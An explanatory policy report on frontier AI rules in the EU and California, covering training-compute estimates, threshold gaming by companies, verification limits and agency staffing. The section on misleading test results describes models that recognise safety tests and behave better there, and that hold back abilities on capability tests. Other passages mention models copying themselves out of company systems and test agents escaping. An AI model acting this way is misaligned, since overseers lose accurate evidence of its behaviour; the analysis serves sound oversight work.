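Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

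6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but only 36% of California's. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a real model of about this size, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train.

The formula suits models that use all their parameters on every token. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, counts only the parameters in use. A company that counted all of them would overstate its training compute.

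A company can instead calculate the total from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's top speed and the average share of that speed the chips achieved. For example, 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, could perform up to 9.0 × 10^25 operations in 66 days. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of top speed, so the real total would be between 2.7 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^25. The company should be able to narrow this range using its own logs.

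The Commission accepts either method if the company believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. This margin matters mainly near the threshold. A company that estimates 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, so it could honestly decide not to notify the AI Office of a model that exceeds the threshold. To reduce this risk, the Commission expects companies to estimate their compute before the main training run and then keep monitoring it.

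### What a company has to count

Suppose a company trains a smaller, 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The company also has the 400-billion-parameter model write a trillion tokens of synthetic data, keeps the best 10% for training and publishes none of it. Finally, it trains the smaller model to imitate the larger one, which is called distillation. The table's amounts for reinforcement learning and abandoned runs are invented.

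| Work | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 9.00 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.90 | Counts | Counts |
| Writing the synthetic data that the company kept | 0.08 | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Writing the synthetic data that it discarded | 0.72 | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Abandoned runs that taught only the researchers | 5.00 | Does not count | Not mentioned |
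| Training the larger model | 36.00 | Does not count | Not mentioned |

Under the EU guidelines, the total is 1.07 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If the company forgot to count the discarded synthetic data, it would get 9.98 × 10^24, just below the threshold. If it counted everything, it would get 5.2 × 10^25, nearly five times the official total.

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but when a smaller model is distilled from a larger one, companies don't have to count the larger model's training compute. This exception is hard to reconcile with the general rule, because the larger model may contribute a great deal to the smaller one's capabilities. Without the exception, though, a small model designed for phones could have a compute total as large as a frontier model's. Epoch AI raises the same question of what to count for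 synthetic data, but leaves it open.

SB 53 gives companies much less guidance. Its compute total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Two companies that do identical work could therefore reach different totals in good faith because they treat synthetic data differently.

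Reinforcement learning used to add little to training compute totals. When companies used a hundred times more compute for initial training than for everything afterwards, leaving out the later training caused an error of about 1%. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies can scale up this later training tenfold every four months. The EU and California both count it, so their rules should handle this growth better than a rule that covered only the initial run.

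### Ways to game the rules

Some companies may try to satisfy a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because EU notifications are confidential and California doesn't collect compute figures. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that companies aren't doing it.

A company could stay just under a threshold by stopping training shortly before the law applied, as some bank customers keep their deposits just below $10,000. This concern is only theoretical so far. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that distillation and similar techniques can reduce the training compute needed for a given level of ability by up to a factor of ten. Growing a small model into a larger one can save 20–76%. With a tenfold saving, a model as capable as the 400-billion-parameter one might need only 3.6 × 10^24 operations,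 well below the EU's threshold.

Companies have good commercial reasons to use these techniques, so using them doesn't prove evasion. For example, Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's unusually low training compute to competition and the difficulty of applying new training methods to a larger model. It does not suggest a regulatory motive.

A leading developer would also lose a lot by staying below the EU's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train Grok-3, or 46 times the threshold. Companies further behind the frontier have more reason to stay below it. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, which tens of models were expected to pass soon. Raising it would exempt many ordinary models, but would also make it easier for companies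 near the frontier to stay below it.

Two companies could each stay under a threshold by splitting the work, with one training a model and the other improving it. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it cannot find out or estimate the original amount, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations for a model in the strictest class.

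Suppose one company trains a model with 9.0 × 10^24 operations and an independent company trains it further with 2.9 × 10^24. The second company has used slightly less than a third of the original amount, so it normally has no developer's duties. Training the finished model took 1.19 × 10^25 operations in total, but neither company would normally have to notify the AI Office. The Commission could still place the model in the strictest class on its own initiative, if it knew about the model.

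No such case is publicly known. Hiring a contractor would not achieve the same result, because the guidelines treat work done on a developer's behalf as the developer's own. SB 53 similarly combines affiliates' revenue, so a large company could not escape the law's main duties by moving its models to a subsidiary with little revenue.

The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that the one-third threshold is high enough to spare most companies that adapt a model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for initial training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). However, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* found that fine-tuning improves general performance by a statistically significant amount once it reaches about 14% of the original compute. A company could therefore measurably improve a model while staying well below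 the threshold. It might also remove a model's safeguards with too little compute for any threshold of this kind to detect.

A developer could also split a training run across many small sites to avoid monitoring. Rahman (2026) simulated this in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* to study what might be possible, but the simulation is not evidence that anyone has done it.

**Calling a new model a minor update.** In California, a developer could avoid a new transparency report by deciding that it had not substantially modified its model. This concern also rests only on argument. The label matters less for counting compute under the EU guidelines, which treat everything a developer does after the main training run as part of the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that such work never creates a new model, however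 much compute it takes, so the developer can't restart the count by changing the name.

Under this approach, a developer that has already notified the office could greatly improve the model without notifying it again, and officials would have to rely on the developer to update its model report. The Commission says it may send more requests for information to companies that have not signed the code, including requests about modifications.

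**Delaying the classification of an incident.** A company could gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished, because the deadlines in California and under the EU's code start only when it knows about an incident. Late disclosures are well documented, but deliberate delay is only alleged. California accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, and missing them would be an honest error. OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to the state, but outsiders don't know how or when it classified each one.

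Under the Commission's guidelines, the AI Office considers serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model reportable, including cyberattacks and a model copying itself out of the company's systems. Naming these events would make it harder for a developer to delay a report by debating for weeks whether one qualifies. A developer could still argue that "related to the model" covers attacks on the model but not attacks by it, because the guidelines do not specify.

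A company could write a framework that it could hardly break, for example by promising to pause development if the risks became unacceptable and letting its own executives decide what is unacceptable. OpenAI conceded in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute that its framework was ambiguous, but no public evidence shows that it chose the wording to avoid being bound.

### How well outsiders can check

In mid-2025, Epoch AI searched for models above the EU's threshold and identified 33. It thought another 22 were below the threshold but could not rule them out. Developers often publish too little to calculate a model's compute, so Epoch AI sometimes infers it from the model's scores on standard tests.

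When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, was 1.5 × 10^25 operations, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An official relying on that estimate would have accused the developer of failing to report a model that was below the threshold.

Epoch AI gives wide error ranges for its estimates and expects them to contain the true figure 90% of the time. The table applies these ranges to an estimate of 3.6 × 10^25.

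| Basis of the estimate | Possible error in either direction | Range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer published the main details | 3 times | 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Important details are unclear | 10 times | 3.6 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Key details are mostly guesses | 31 times | 1.2 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^27 |

Even the narrowest range runs from just above the EU's threshold to just above California's. An honest company's figure, with its 30% margin, would be far more precise. Outsiders can therefore catch a company that understates its compute by a factor of 50, but not one that understates it by 10% to stay below a threshold.

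This uncertainty matters for GPT-5. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which would put the model below California's threshold, but 52% more would put it above. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, slightly less than its estimate for GPT-5, though it later judged that GPT-4.5 very likely used more compute than GPT-5. These estimates are too rough to rank two similar models or prove a violation.

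Officials could check a company's figure better with records from a data centre. In the earlier example, 16,000 chips running at top speed for 66 days could have performed 9.0 × 10^25 operations. If the company reported only 9.0 × 10^24, its chips would have averaged just 10% of their top speed, when 30–50% is normal. Officials could then ask the company to explain the gap, which might have an innocent cause such as long breakdowns.

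This check works only if officials know which chips trained which model. A large company trains several models at once and uses many of its chips to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100 chips in 2025. With 1 million H100s, a company could train dozens of models the size of GPT-4 at the same time. OpenAI has enough computing power to train a model above any of the thresholds, but its total capacity does not show which of its models exceeded them.

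*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examines hardware-based ways to verify how companies use their chips. These methods could make compute reports more trustworthy, but they would not strengthen the weak connection between compute and danger.

### Why honest test results can mislead

A company can run a dangerous-capability or safety test carefully, report the result truthfully and still mislead officials, because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. Such recognition makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, although it does not prove that the model behaves differently as a result.

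Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model breaks its instructions in 5% of real tasks. When it recognises a test, it does so only 0.5% of the time, and it recognises 80% of tests. The company would measure a failure rate of

(0.80 × 0.5%) + (0.20 × 5%) = 1.4%.

The real rate is more than three times as high. Running ten times as many tests would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. An outside evaluator using the same tests would get the same result, and an auditor checking the company's records would confirm that the company reported it correctly.

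Capability tests can understate what a model can do, which officials might not expect. A model that does badly on a hacking test may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. A good result is therefore stronger evidence of ability than a poor result is of inability, because a model rarely succeeds at a difficult task by accident.

Companies can make their tests more realistic, and can tell officials how often a model remarked that it was in a test. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, so it probably recognises tests at least this often. Officials should also compare test results with incidents and with the model's behaviour in ordinary use. If a model almost never fails its tests but keeps causing incidents, the tests are probably missing some of its failures.

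### What each remedy can detect

| Remedy | What it can expose or deter | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for false statements | Lies that the company expects someone to discover | Honest mistakes and vague promises |
| Whistleblower channels | Concealment, and the motive for an unusual decision | Problems that no employee has noticed |
| Audits | Miscounted compute, skipped tests and broken promises | Weak promises that the company keeps |
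| Government inspections and tests | Missing records, and abilities that the company's tests failed to find | Behaviour that appears only in real use |

Regulators cannot find errors through penalties, so they need the other three remedies for that. Penalties work best against a specific false claim, such as a wrong compute total in reply to a formal EU request. A company that made an honest counting error needs clearer instructions more than a larger fine. California could reduce such errors at little expense by publishing a list of what counts toward the total, as the Commission has done.

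Whistleblowers are the best source of evidence about intent. A training log might show that a company stopped at 9.8 × 10^24 operations, but an employee could reveal whether it stopped to avoid the law or because the model was no longer improving. However, SB 53 mainly protects safety staff, who may know less about compute than the engineers who schedule training runs.

An auditor could check a compute total fairly easily by comparing the formula's result with the hardware logs, then asking about synthetic data and later training. Illinois's audits will instead check compliance with safety frameworks, so they may catch a skipped test but not necessarily a miscounted training run. Illinois could add the compute check with little extra work, because the auditor will already be examining the company's records.

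According to Mondaq, EU officials can interview staff and inspect premises when they investigate certain AI systems, including systems whose developer also built the underlying model. For the model itself, they rely on evaluations and requests for information. An evaluation can show whether a model reported as small is unusually capable, though not how many operations the company used to train it. If the model is unusually capable, the AI Office could place it in the strictest class without first proving that the company had miscounted.

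If a developer's framework prohibits nothing, none of these remedies can establish a breach. To fix this, lawmakers would have to set a minimum standard for frameworks or let an agency reject those too vague to enforce.

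## Whether agencies can read and act on what they receive

The agencies that receive reports on frontier AI differ greatly in their ability to judge whether a report's evidence supports its conclusions. The EU's AI Office has about 40 people in its safety unit, while California budgeted for two posts at Cal OES.

### Staff, money and powers

In June 2026 Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Press counts in late July were slightly lower, at 37 in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, and 36 in Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Some staff may have left, or the Commission may have counted differently.

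The safety unit and the office's compliance unit together had 71 staff, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) mentions 38 additional people, who are probably part of the same expansion.

California's governor requested two posts for Cal OES and eight for the attorney general's department to implement SB 53. In May, staff of the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review recommended approving both requests (*Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda*, 2026). The California State Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved them. How many of the posts the state has filled is not publicly known.

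The SB 53 posts make up about 0.1% of Cal OES's roughly 1,900 positions, most of which are for disaster and grant work. According to the budget documents, the staff in these posts will set up channels for companies and the public to submit reports, but the documents do not mention assessing those reports.

In the first table, "unclear" means that no reliable public figure is known.

| Agency | Staff for frontier AI | Money | Date and source |
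|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office safety unit | 36 to just over 40 | Unclear | June–July 2026: Virkkunen's reply to Parliament; press counts |
| Cal OES | 2 posts | $618,000 a year | May 2026: state budget proposal |
| California attorney general | 8 posts | $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year | May 2026: state budget proposal |
| New York's DIGIT | 1 full-time hire, plus existing department staff | $10.4 million | September 2026: governor's announcement; state budget, as reported by Finance.ua |
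| US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Unclear | Unclear | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Unclear | Unclear | None |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Unclear, and it may outsource some testing | Unclear | Spring 2024: lawyers' accounts to Bit Wise |

The second table compares what the agencies can do with a report.

| Agency | Computing and model access | Protection of secrets | Strongest relevant power | Legal or official source |
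|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Can demand access to models; its own computing power is unclear | Confidentiality rules | Withdraw a model from the market | AI Act (2024), in force for these powers since August 2026 |
| Cal OES | No access to models under SB 53 | Secure portal; only staff who need the internal-use summaries may see them | Pass incident reports to other authorities | SB 53 (2025) |
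| California attorney general | No right to test models under SB 53 | Employees' reports exempt from records requests | Sue for penalties | SB 53 (2025) |
| DIGIT | Help from a research centre at Binghamton University | Reports exempt from records requests | Write new reporting rules | RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 |
| BIS | Unclear | Federal law barred publication of its 2024 survey answers | Restrict exports, though its power over online models is uncertain | Defense Production Act; export order of June 2026 |
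| CAISI | Developers supply models voluntarily, often with safeguards removed | Can test in classified settings | None over developers | NIST announcement, May 2026 |
| CAC | Companies supply test accounts | Unclear | Keep a public chatbot off the market | Interim Measures (August 2023) |

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the agency best able to test a model, but it cannot restrict one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has that power but currently receives no regular reports on frontier models. Both belong to the Commerce Department, so they could easily work together, but CAISI is not publicly known to have checked Amazon's warning before the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

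### How much Cal OES would have to read

Cal OES does not publish how many reports it receives, so any estimate of its workload depends on assumptions. Suppose ten large frontier developers each send four internal-use summaries a year. Each summary has 20 pages, and an official spends an hour per page comparing it with the company's framework and earlier summaries and writing questions. That takes

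10 × 4 × 20 × 1 = 800 hours.

If developers also file ten incident reports a year and each takes 40 hours to assess, the total rises to 1,200 hours. Two officials who each work 1,700 hours a year, and spend half their time on the portal, the annual report and other administration, would have 1,700 hours left between them, which is enough to keep up. If administration took three-quarters of their time, they would have only 850 hours left and would fall behind.

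The next table changes one assumption at a time. The ranges are guesses, except for the upper limit on the number of developers, which comes from the US Commerce Department's 2024 estimate of at most 15 companies above its thresholds.

| Assumption | Main estimate | Range | Total hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developers | 10 | 5 to 15 | 800 to 1,600 |
| Summaries per developer | 4 | 2 to 4 | 800 to 1,200 |
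| Pages per summary | 20 | 5 to 60 | 600 to 2,800 |
| Hours per page | 1 | 0.1 to 10 | 480 to 8,400 |
| Incident reports | 10 | 0 to 30 | 800 to 2,000 |
| Hours per incident report | 40 | 10 to 100 | 900 to 1,800 |

The number of officials Cal OES needs depends mostly on how long they spend on each page. They can read a page in six minutes, but checking its claims against the company's test records might be possible in ten hours, which would require about ten officials instead of two. However, Cal OES does not receive those records under SB 53, so hiring more people would not be enough to let it check the claims. Two officials may be enough for the thin summaries the law requires.

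The number of incident reports could matter more if California adopts the wider reporting duty that state officials recommended in November 2026. OpenAI alone told the attorney general about more than 80 losses of control. If ten developers each reported 80 incidents a year, spending even two hours on each report would take 1,600 hours, nearly all the time available. Ziosi and her co-authors say California has to decide early how to triage information about incidents. Officials could, for example, start with incidents involving other organisations' systems and leave minor errors until later.

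Capacity depends on expertise as well as hours. A summary might cover biological weapons, network security and a model's ability to deceive its developer, and two officials are unlikely to be expert in all of these. Cal OES could draw some knowledge from its own California Cybersecurity Integration Center, since it presents the reporting portal on that centre's web page. The governor also requested two staff positions for an AI cybersecurity guide that another law requires the centre to write.

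The AI Office has a heavier load but many more people. If 15 developers each sent three 100-page model reports a year, and officials spent two hours on each page, the reading would take 9,000 hours, or a year's work for slightly more than five full-time staff. The safety unit could manage that, but it would need many of the same experts to evaluate models and investigate companies.

### Evidence that agencies use their expertise

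The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incomplete incident reports, which shows that officials could recognise some gaps, though press coverage had helped them. The office is not publicly known to have rejected a framework or model report, or to have used its new powers to commission an evaluation.

Since 2026 the office has also had a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before the enforcement powers took effect in August. The panel can cover specialised subjects that a unit of about 40 cannot, but its members may have less time than permanent staff, which would matter most in an emergency.

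*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, took part in a meeting of the AI Act's Advisory Forum on November 16. At the same meeting, the AI Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The office is therefore following the subjects that developers must report on. No systemic-risk alert from the panel is publicly known.

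Chinese officials have used their expertise most visibly. Before launch, they make companies fix chatbots that give bad answers, but the known tests mostly concern forbidden content. CAISI has more experience measuring dangerous capabilities, but it gained that experience through voluntary testing.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, appears better prepared than Cal OES to pursue a company. In late 2025 he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Whether he has filled these posts is not publicly known. His lawsuit against OpenAI shows that his office can build a case about complex AI incidents, but it does not show that the office can judge a company's safety tests.

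Legislators also considered requiring the attorney general's department to develop AI expertise. Under SB 69, a 2025 bill, the department would designate an AI team and report each year on the team's work. Two committees approved the bill unanimously, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025).

Cal OES is not publicly known to have asked a developer a follow-up question or returned an inadequate summary, but the filings are confidential, so it may have done so privately.

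### Delays, vacancies and criticism

The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal. The office's director was therefore also running the unit for the first five months of developers' reporting duties. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. That matters less for a manager, who can draw on his staff's expertise, than it would for the people who evaluate models.

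The office also took a long time to find a lead scientific adviser. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant when Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* came out in 2025. By late July 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford.

A report by the think tank Pour Demain found the EU AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If the Commission fills the posts it expects in 2027, the office's safety and compliance units will have about 111 people, some of whom will work on other parts of the Act. Critics were still faulting the pace and funding of enforcement in October 2026 (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

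In California, companies had to start reporting in January 2026, but the state requested money for the new positions only from the budget year that began in July, so Cal OES had to rely on existing staff for the first six months. Because SB 53 was amended late, the Legislature's fiscal analysis did not include the bill's costs, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review.

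The same committee's staff criticised Cal OES over a different technical project, a new emergency-call system. Cal OES had expected to finish it by 2022 but now expects to finish in 2030. The staff wrote that the agency's earlier updates had omitted or understated significant problems. This is weak evidence about how Cal OES is handling AI reports, because SB 53 needs a much simpler system and different staff, but it is a reason for legislators to check. No official audit of any agency's handling of AI reports is publicly known.

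### Whether to require reports before hiring experts

Critics can argue that reports are wasted until an agency has staff who understand them. A summary of a model's abilities may be outdated within months, so an expert who arrives a year later could do little with it. Early reports might even do harm if officials assume that a company is safe because it filed every document on time.

Supporters can reply that governments rarely hire experts before there is work for them. California's budget documents support this, citing SB 53 as the reason for 11 new posts: two at Cal OES, eight in the attorney general's department and one at the Department of Technology. The Department of Technology post is for a manager who will coordinate the state's AI safety work with the other agencies, and the department also requested $360,000 for temporary staff or consultants (California Senate Committee on Budget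 and Fiscal Review). The state would probably not have created most of these posts without SB 53.

But a duty to receive reports does not necessarily give an agency the right skills. Cal OES's positions are for setting up reporting channels, and Bonta announced his search for technologists as part of enforcing several AI laws. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute developed some of the strongest testing expertise in government, though companies had no duty to report to them. They learned by testing models, which teaches staff more about measuring capabilities than reading summaries does.

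Reporting duties therefore do create government posts, as supporters argue, but critics are right that this doesn't guarantee expertise. A government can avoid much of the problem by hiring before the reports arrive, and New York came closer to doing so than California. New York's office had no name around the time Hochul signed the law, according to the law firm Davis Polk, but it announced its first full-time hire more than three months before companies' duties begin.

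An agency that does not yet have enough experts should assign the ones it has to assess test results first, because test results lose their value sooner than frameworks and dated incident reports.

### Outside verifiers as a substitute

California is encouraging independent auditors through SB 813 and AB 1405, and they could bring in expertise that the state does not employ. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that they would assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the public cannot expect the industry to "grade its own homework".

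Auditors could save officials a lot of time. In the example above, checking every summary against test records would take 8,000 hours a year. If each of the ten developers instead hired an auditor to do this work, and Cal OES spent 40 hours on each annual audit report, the agency would need only 400 hours. Auditors could also see records that SB 53 does not give the state, because the companies would provide them for the audit.

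The audits are voluntary, so the companies that most need one can decline. Officials could treat a refusal as a reason to look more closely, but a small company might decline only because of the cost. Cal OES would also need someone who can recognise a poor audit, or it would be trusting the auditor instead of the company.

An auditor also cannot act for the state in an emergency. If agents from a developer's internal test were attacking another company, an auditor might help explain how they escaped, but only officials could issue a public warning or go to court.

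Company insiders are another source of expertise. The AI Office's whistleblower tool lets officials ask whistleblowers follow-up questions without learning who they are, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. An engineer could explain what a misleading test result means, though officials would still need to check the explanation.

### People who move between agencies and developers

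Agencies can also gain expertise by hiring from the companies they supervise or from other governments. Simon Möller joined the AI Office from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Transformer. Former employees of a developer may know which records a company keeps and which questions it would find hard to answer. People who have tested models for another government bring similar skills with fewer commercial ties.

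An official who used to work for a developer may also be too sympathetic to it, or may still own its shares. Officials who leave to join a developer know how their agency chooses whom to investigate, and perhaps know competitors' secrets. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to avoid antagonising it long before applying for a job. No such conflict is publicly known to have changed a decision about a frontier model.

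California's community of specialists is small, as the moves by contributors to the Carnegie report illustrate. A ban on hiring anyone with links to the industry would exclude many of the people best able to read the reports.

Agencies can instead require staff to sell their shares, stay out of cases involving a recent employer and wait before joining a company they have supervised. These rules are harder for a small agency to follow. If one of two officials at Cal OES had to stay out of a case, the other would handle it alone, whereas the AI Office could assign another member of its safety unit. A long waiting period could also discourage applicants who expect to return to the industry, especially if the state cannot match developers' salaries.
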